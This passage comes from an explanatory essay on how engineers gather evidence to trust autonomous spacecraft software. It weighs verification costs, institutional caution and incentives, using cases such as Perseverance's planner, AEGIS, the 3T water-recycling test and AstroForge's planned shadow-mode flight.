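A robot that stacks boxes, for example, might work inside a fence with one gate that cuts power to the motors when opened. The stacking software may plan a bad movement and break boxes, but the robot can't hit anybody while people stay outside, so the safety claim is mainly about the gate. Engineers can open and close the gate every 20 seconds and complete 3,000 trials in less than 17 hours. If the power goes off every time, they can claim less than one failure in 1,000 openings. A Mars rover's planner would need 8.4 years to support the same claim. The engineers would still have to allow for wear,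 since the switch may become less reliable as it ages.

A technician sometimes has to guide the robot by hand from inside the fence. The international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, limits the robot to 250 millimetres per second in this mode. If the robot takes half a second to react to a stop button, it moves 12.5 centimetres before it starts braking. At two metres per second it would move a metre. Like the gate, the speed limit reduces the injury the robot could cause without anyone having to verify the program that plans its movements.

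A rover's engineers can restrict its planner to a small set of reversible activities, even though they can't fence off part of Mars. This makes the rover less useful, just as keeping factory robots away from workers makes those robots less useful.

### Why the method transfers badly to deep space

By August 2026, Perseverance had driven about 42 kilometers. Waymo's cars together cover that distance in under five seconds. NASA would need many more rovers to collect driving evidence nearly as fast, and each rover costs far more than a car.

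A deep-space mission also can't phase in its software as Waymo did. A person watching from Earth can't take over in time, and a probe on its way to Neptune has nowhere easier to practise the flyby. It can practise during the cruise between planets, but the cruise is quiet and very unlike the flyby. Engineers may also change the software during the journey to fix bugs or adapt it to a broken instrument. By the time the mission has a long record, it may be nearly over, and the next mission will have a different spacecraft and destination.

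Operating experience can still support a reliability claim about a component that several missions reuse. For example, records from several rovers running the same navigation program can be combined if the rovers and terrain are similar. A team can also tolerate small failures if its rover can stop safely, so it can let the software attempt more as the record grows. This resembles Waymo's approach, but with one vehicle instead of a fleet.

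### Satellite constellations

Large groups of similar satellites in low Earth orbit are the closest thing in space to a fleet of robotaxis. The operator of 5,000 satellites collects 5,000 satellite-days of experience every day. The operator can try new software on a few satellites first, communicates with them often, and can replace any that fail.

When tracking data predicts that another object will come too close, SpaceX's Starlink satellites can already plan and carry out an avoidance manoeuvre without human approval. Such manoeuvres are routine in a large constellation, so the operator can quickly build up a long record for this one narrow task.

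Most predicted close approaches, however, would end in a miss even without a manoeuvre. Suppose satellites manoeuvre 30,000 times, and each time the chance of a collision without the manoeuvre is one in 100,000. Without any of the manoeuvres, the expected number of collisions would be only 0.3, and there would be a 74 per cent chance of none. The absence of collisions is therefore almost no evidence that the software works. A better test is whether each satellite reached its planned position and increased its distance from the other object. If all 30,000 manoeuvres passed that test, the operator could claim a failure rate below one in 10,000.

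Even this claim assumes independent trials, which satellites running the same software do not provide. They may all mishandle the same unusual event, such as a solar storm that expands the upper atmosphere and makes thousands of orbit predictions wrong at once. An operator that flies 5,000 satellites for one calm day accumulates 5,000 satellite-days without learning how the software handles a storm.

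## Trust, cost and mission risk in the decision to accept autonomy

Mission managers have to decide whether to use an autonomous planner before they have complete evidence about it. They usually have test results, perhaps a few proofs and a short flight record, and the alternative is a ground team that already does the job. Most managers keep the ground team. Many engineers think this is because verification is difficult, while others blame NASA's culture, incentives, flight computers or mission design.

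### The argument from verification

The claim that verification is the obstacle rests on a comparison of costs:

1. Before managers delegate decisions to software, they need evidence that it won't endanger the mission.
2. That evidence usually costs more than leaving the decisions to people on the ground.
3. The extra science that the software would bring rarely makes up the difference.
4. Managers therefore leave the decisions on the ground.

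Freed and colleagues write that managers usually consider intelligent control software "an unacceptable source of risk", an attitude they find easy to understand. The software makes decisions that are too complex for conventional programs, so people have trouble inspecting it. It is also typically either a research product, shaped by the need to publish, or a program built for one mission, so its first use is on that mission.

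Freed and colleagues' best-known example is the Remote Agent, which was given partial control of Deep Space 1 for two weeks instead of the whole mission and ran for only a fraction of that time. Chien puts the total at about 48 hours, while JPL's figures for the two runs add up to about 35. Even so, Freed and colleagues call this degree of acceptance exceptional. The mission clearly limited the harm that the Remote Agent could do. It is less clear whether the cost of testing was the reason for the limited role, because they don't estimate what it would have cost to justify a larger one.

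Chien writes that testing can be extremely expensive because it requires simulators, test oracles and a lot of computing time. In SpaceNews (2019), Blaine Levedahl of Olis Robotics said that fully autonomous systems would be extremely expensive to develop, and asked, "Is it worth the cost?" He preferred to keep an operator involved and add autonomy gradually, which is roughly the approach his company sells. Neither he nor Chien compares the cost of verifying a planner with the cost of the ground team it would replace, so the argument about cost is still a matter of judgement.

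Hobbs and colleagues describe a "trust gap", an idea they take from earlier work, in which software must fly to earn trust but must be trusted before it can fly. Some evidence comes only from flight, so no amount of spending on ground tests can provide it. Freed and colleagues think a long history of use may be the best source of trust in complex software, and new software has no such history. Engineers can get past this problem if someone offers them a flight on which failure would do little harm. Hobbs and colleagues got such a flight on a CubeSat, a small satellite built from standard units.

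### How much evidence is enough

The evidence a manager needs depends on what a failure would cost. Suppose a planner raises a rover's output by 10 per cent, about the gain reported for Perseverance's planner. Each day of use then adds a tenth of a day's work. A manager who cares only about the total amount of work should accept the planner if its failures cost less than that on average:

daily probability of failure × days of work lost per failure < 0.1

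The rule of three then gives the number of failure-free days that would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that failures are rare enough.

| Result of a failure | Highest acceptable rate | Failure-free days needed |
|---|---|---|
| One wasted day | 1 in 10 days | About 30 |
| Five days in safe mode | 1 in 50 days | About 150 |
| Loss of a rover with 1,000 days of work left | 1 in 10,000 days | About 30,000 |

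Thirty thousand Martian days is 84 Earth years, so operating experience alone can't justify using a planner that could lose the rover, even to a manager with no special fear of loss. If the worst the planner can do is waste a day, a month of trials is enough.

A manager who considered losing the rover ten times worse than missing the work would want 300,000 days. Even 30,000 days was unattainable, so a manager could refuse without being excessively cautious.

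The calculation leaves out ground tests and proofs, which might persuade a manager much sooner. It also shows why onboard checkers are useful: a checker that turns a possible loss into five days of safe mode cuts the requirement from 30,000 days to 150, provided that someone has verified the checker. The difficulty of verification is therefore a convincing explanation for why managers refuse software that could destroy a spacecraft, but a much weaker one when mistakes would have only minor consequences.

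### Conservative institutions

Amini, Azari and colleagues (2020) put most of the blame on institutions in *Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a white paper written mostly by JPL staff to influence NASA's planetary programme. They cite a 1980 report to NASA, by a group that included the astronomer Carl Sagan, which called the agency's use of computer science and machine intelligence "conservative and unimaginative". They think the criticism still applies, and they cite a similar complaint from ESA's experimental OPS-SAT mission about projects that reuse old technology when they could try something new.

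The 1980 report also predicted that autonomous mission control would cut operating costs to 1 per cent of their 1975 level by 2000. That didn't happen. Amini and colleagues believe that experience since then supports the prediction, but their example, the time Earth Observing-1 saved by discarding cloudy pictures, falls far short of a 99 per cent saving.

Amini and colleagues' better evidence is that missions don't regularly use autonomous functions that have already flown successfully and offer a lot of value for little risk. Once a function has flown, some evidence that it works already exists, which should make it easier for managers to accept, but the software still needs a new model and new tests on the next spacecraft. The paper also doesn't count how many missions considered these functions and rejected them, and it is partly a request for investment in autonomy.

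Managers may prefer old software because new software is hard to verify. If tests reveal little about a new planner, a flight record is valuable evidence, and a manager who chooses software with "heritage" gets that evidence with little extra work. Culture is a separate explanation only if people reject good evidence, or still prefer the old software after the new software has a comparable record.

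### Who gains and who pays

NASA appoints a board to investigate when it loses a spacecraft, but nobody investigates when a healthy spacecraft fails to take photographs it could have taken. Freed and colleagues observe that recent failures blamed on software had made managers warier, especially of complex programs.

According to Amini and colleagues, competition between proposed missions also pushes engineers towards familiar designs, because reviewers may see autonomy as a risk even where it would reduce risk, for instance by letting a spacecraft repeat a failed measurement. They suggest that reviewers should also consider the risk of leaving new technology out.

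The people who would pay for the evidence are often not those who would benefit from it. Amini and colleagues estimate that NASA spent $2.4 billion on science mission operations over ten years, and calculate that running those missions 20 per cent more efficiently would have freed $480 million. No single mission would have received that money. Suppose that evidence for a reusable planner costs $60 million and that the planner saves each mission $15 million. If the first mission paid for the evidence alone, it would lose $45 million, so its manager would be right to refuse, even though six missions together would gain $30 million.

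Verification can therefore be too expensive for any individual manager and still be worth funding for NASA as a whole. The example favors autonomy, because missions can share evidence about a planner's search engine more easily than evidence about its model. But it suggests that the verification problem is partly about who funds the work. Amini and colleagues similarly complain that NASA's directorates have struggled to coordinate their investments in autonomy.

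### Small computers and undemanding missions

Perseverance's planner uses a simple method partly because it had to fit into the rover's limited computing resources. Computing limits were already a problem in the Apollo programme, whose programmers, Chien notes, didn't have enough memory to meet their stated requirements.

Weak computers restrict the kinds of planner that can fly, but they are unlikely to be the reason missions refuse planners altogether, since Deep Space 1 ran one in 1999. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a trained control network is usually small enough for an embedded computer, because the heavy computation happens during training on the ground. Better computers would also make verification easier. The small satellite IPEX ran Linux, so its software behaved much the same on an engineer's workstation as on the flight processor, which simplified testing.

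Mission design probably explains more of the reluctance to accept autonomy. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that NASA has flown successful missions without much autonomy for decades and knows how to design more of them. Planning software might add some science to such a mission, but the mission can succeed without the software.

Deep Impact's impactor had to navigate for itself because it had to hit a comet about 7 kilometres across at 10 kilometres per second, and engineers couldn't determine the comet's exact size, shape and orbit from the ground. This need may have led the mission team to consider autonomy, but they still wanted evidence that they could trust it. Amini and colleagues write that engineers could model and supervise the impactor's decisions well enough to trust them.

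Some proposed missions would need far more autonomy. Intrepid, a concept for a lunar rover, would travel 1,800 kilometres in four years, with people stepping in at most once every 6 to 16 kilometres. Perseverance took about five and a half years to cover 42 kilometres. A proposed Mercury lander would have to work through six weeks of night without contact with Earth. The usual comparison of costs doesn't apply to these missions, because people on the ground couldn't do the job at any price. If NASA passes over such missions because nobody can verify the software, verification will have limited autonomy even if no manager ever rejects a planner.

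### Telling the explanations apart

When Freed and colleagues wrote in the mid-2000s, nobody had comprehensively studied why missions reject autonomy. They wanted a study that involved managers and engineers as well as the software's developers. It could look for cases in which one suspected obstacle changed while the others stayed roughly the same.

| Suspected obstacle | Change that should increase adoption |
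|---|---|
| Verification | Cheaper or better evidence for the same managers |
| Culture | New review habits, with no new evidence |
| Incentives | Reviews that count missed science as a loss |
| Computers | A faster flight processor |
| Mission design | Selection of missions that people can't run from Earth |

Records of past design decisions would also help. A record of a team dropping a planner after estimating the cost of testing it, for example, would support the verification claim. Amini and colleagues write that most planetary mission teams rarely even consider autonomous capabilities. If so, verification costs can't be the immediate reason for leaving autonomy out in most cases, although designers may have assumed that the costs would be too high and never checked.

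Real cases usually differ in more than one way. Companies that land reusable rocket stages have different incentives from NASA and better evidence from repeated flights, so it is unclear from their success which difference mattered more.

### AEGIS and the choice of rocks

AEGIS is software that searches a rover's wide-angle images for rocks that match criteria set by scientists, then aims a narrow-field instrument at one of them. JPL first developed it for the Mars Exploration Rovers. Mini-TES, one of the two instruments it was meant to aim there, failed before engineers had approved the software for use. Later versions aim Curiosity's ChemCam, which fires a laser at a rock to determine its composition, and Perseverance's SuperCam.

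Amini and colleagues report that, on Curiosity, AEGIS hit scientists' preferred outcrops more than 93 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for blind targeting, which aims the instrument without first looking at what is there. This comparison shows only that AEGIS does better than a guess, not whether it chooses as well as a scientist would. But a scientist would need a picture from the rover and another ground-loop cycle, while AEGIS can work when the rover would otherwise be waiting.

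If AEGIS picks an uninteresting rock, the mission loses one measurement. Its engineers still reviewed the requirements and the code, which runs to just under 30,000 lines, and tested the software on platforms ranging from workstations to full rovers on Earth. Its use on three generations of rover counts against the idea that NASA's culture rejects autonomy in general. It fits fairly well with the claim that verification is the obstacle, since a mission needs much less evidence when mistakes do so little harm.

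### Perseverance's planner, one step at a time

Freed and colleagues recommend handing over control in small steps rather than asking managers for "large leaps of faith". A mission might first let software adjust the timing of a sequence, then change the order of activities, then choose between ways of reaching a goal. Later the software could decide which goals to pursue, and finally interrupt and resume activities. It becomes less predictable at each step, but people have had time to learn how it behaves.

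Perseverance's planner took some of these steps on a working flagship rover. It began adjusting the rover's schedule in October 2023, the year JPL had targeted and about 32 months after landing. Before the planner went into service, Chien said it would control most of the rover's activities, including when the rover wakes and sleeps, and could choose between alternatives in a limited way. People still provide and rank the activities, so the planner doesn't set scientific goals.

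According to Chien, the long wait gave the planner's developers better evidence, because they could test it on scenarios from about a year of the rover's own operations. A planner that had to work from the day of landing could not have been tested this way.

The wait also left the mission with less to lose. If a rover has only 100 days of work left, a manager using the earlier calculation could accept one loss in 1,000 days, ten times the rate for a rover with 1,000 days left. The Earth Observing-1 team likewise tried its autonomy software after the planned mission. Amini and colleagues want NASA to try autonomy software on every extended mission.

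If work on autonomy starts late, engineers can no longer build a different spacecraft or a smaller ground system around the software. Freed and colleagues also warn that the benefits of automation may come in jumps. A mission saves the most when it can remove a whole connection between the spacecraft and the ground, and until then partial automation may cost more than none. A cautious manager might try the first step, see little gain and stop there. This is a weakness of the gradual approach, though Perseverance's gain in productivity shows that an early step can sometimes be worth its cost.

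Earlier successes haven't always led to wider use. Amini and colleagues say that technology demonstrations such as the Remote Agent don't turn into routine use on science missions. Earth Observing-1 is a partial counterexample, since its experimental software became the main operations system, but on the same satellite. A new mission has a new spacecraft and new managers, who also have to be persuaded.

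### Three months of night shifts

Freed and colleagues also describe how a group of engineers on Earth came to trust autonomy software. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, a program called 3T ran an experimental system that recycled waste water for use in space habitats. Like the Remote Agent, 3T had a planner and an executive, with a layer of simpler control programs underneath. It handled more than 200 sensors and actuators.

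The engineers had seen 3T work in smaller tests over the previous four years, but at first they kept someone in the laboratory overnight. After three months they let it run unattended. It ran without supervision for nearly 99 per cent of the test (6,684 of 6,768 hours).

The record was good but not perfect. About every six weeks, bad data from the centre's network cut off the executive, usually in the hours after the last evening check, and the pumps stayed at their last settings. One such failure drew air into a set of filter membranes and ruined them. The software team then added timers that put each part of the system into a protected state if it received nothing from the executive for a set time, such as five minutes. This prevented further damage for the rest of the test.

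The engineers could also take over a single pump or valve without stopping everything else. When they had to flush some tubes by hand, the drop in pressure kept setting off an automatic shutdown, so the software team gave them a way to suspend it for 20 minutes.

Freed and colleagues think these adjustments were essential to the engineers' trust, and that a shorter test would not have revealed the need for most of them. The case is encouraging for autonomy, but the engineers could replace the membranes and repair the software the next morning. On a distant spacecraft, the same failure might have ended the mission before anyone learned to trust the program.

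Once the engineers trusted the system enough to stop watching it, they took a long time to work out what had happened when something broke. The software team had to add displays, alarms and logs to help them catch up.

### Explaining what the software did

Controllers of an autonomous spacecraft face the same difficulty with far less data. Suppose a probe flying past Neptune's moon Triton has a ranked list of targets. Its camera resets, one observation takes longer than planned, and the onboard planner skips a target near the bottom of the list. The ground team finds a picture missing and needs to know whether the planner made a sensible choice or the camera is faulty.

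Castano and colleagues designed tools for this purpose at JPL. The tools would show each decision the software made and connect it to the goals the software had received, the state of the spacecraft and what its instruments had detected. They would also help controllers estimate the craft's present state, which the software may have changed in response to something nobody on Earth has seen yet. A new team member, the autonomy engineer, would be responsible for the software's overall behaviour. Castano and colleagues concluded from the preliminary results of a trial with mock-ups that the tools were suitable. Tools to explain a plan before the spacecraft receives it were still to come, though Chien reports that the ground version of Perseverance's planner can already help its team understand possible plans.

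An explanation can make people trust software more without making it more reliable. Hobbs and colleagues write that trust should ideally match the system's performance and the situation. An explanation tool serves that aim well if it also helps operators notice bad decisions.

People also find it easier to judge a model they can read or have written themselves. Freed and colleagues note that the specialists who design attitude control often write its algorithms too. On the Remote Agent, autonomy researchers wrote most of the models with help from the spacecraft's engineers, and needed many revisions to get them right. The project's final report recommended simpler modelling languages so that spacecraft experts could write the models themselves.

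### An argument the reviewers didn't see

An assurance case is a structured argument, like Waymo's safety cases. It divides a large claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. For example, the claim that a new planner won't harm a satellite might depend on two others: that the existing flight software will reject any dangerous command from the planner, and that it will take over if the planner stops.

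Smith, Feather and colleagues (2020), in *Software Assurance of Autonomous Spacecraft Control*, tried this on planning and execution software for a CubeSat already in orbit, apparently JPL's ASTERIA space telescope. Making the argument led them to concentrate on how the new software would interact with the old. They met the development team six times, for about an hour each, and studied the documents between meetings. Their analysis confirmed that the developers had dealt with the known hazards, and identified one safeguard that needed particular care. It also found possible hazards in features that the first experiments wouldn't use.

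This evidence took very little of the developers' time and more of the analysts'. The developers found the method useful for organising discussions but did not adopt it to present information at the formal review. Smith and colleagues attribute this to a reluctance to depart from JPL's established review practice. The project team was already asking its reviewers to accept an unfamiliar experiment, and an unfamiliar kind of argument would have made this harder.

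Habit kept a useful form of evidence out of a review here, which slightly supports the cultural explanation, but the project still prepared the experiment.

### AstroForge's plan to fly without commands

AstroForge, a company that hopes to mine asteroids, plans a much larger step. Wall (2026) reports in *Without a single command from the ground* that the company will first run its autonomy system, Solo, in shadow mode on a spacecraft called DeepSpace-2. Solo will receive live data and make decisions, but the spacecraft won't act on them. People will control the craft as usual and can compare Solo's choices with their own.

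The company then intends to launch Autonomy-1 in 2027 and claims it will be the first spacecraft to "complete its entire mission after separation without a single command from the ground". How impressive that would be depends on how much Autonomy-1 has to decide, since a satellite that only broadcasts a radio beacon doesn't need commands either.

Shadow mode tests software on real sensor data cheaply and safely, but it shares a weakness with the recorded-data tests that Hobbs and colleagues criticise. In both, the software's decisions don't affect the data it receives next. Suppose Solo would start an engine burn ten minutes earlier than the ground team. The spacecraft follows the ground team, so Solo makes its next decision from the position that the team's burn produced. A long flight could test thousands of Solo's individual choices without showing where a series of them would have taken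 the craft.

The schedule may also leave little time to learn from the shadow flight. DeepSpace-2 was due to share a launch with IM-3, a lunar lander built by Intuitive Machines. Foust (2026), in *Dodging bullets and firing blanks*, reported in October that IM-3 had slipped into 2027. NASA's schedule now lists it for early that year, according to Jspace News' *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3* (2026). Autonomy-1 appears to depend on the Nova rocket. Nova had never flown when Dinner (2026), in *Stoke Space raises $1 billion for fully reusable rockets*, reported a target of early 2027 for its first launch.

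By December 2026 there was no public sign that either spacecraft had flown or that AstroForge had changed its plans. If DeepSpace-2 waits for the lander and Autonomy-1 launches on time, the company might have to rely on Solo after a short trial or none at all.

AstroForge has had trouble with an earlier spacecraft, Odin, that depended on a command from Earth. According to the company's *odin learnings*, an automatic sequence at the start of the mission switched on the probe's flight computers and attitude control and deployed its solar panels. The company knew before launch that the sequence would not switch on the power amplifier, which the probe needed to send telemetry to the ground, so somebody had to send a command to turn it on. One more step in the sequence would have removed that dependence without software that makes its own decisions.

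The plan offers a test of the rival explanations. AstroForge can use the same published verification methods as NASA, but it answers to investors and is risking its own spacecraft. Its willingness to try Autonomy-1 suggests that incentives affect how much evidence an organisation demands. A successful flight would provide little evidence about Solo's reliability. By the same 95 per cent confidence standard as before, one success in one attempt can't rule out a failure rate as high as 95 per cent.
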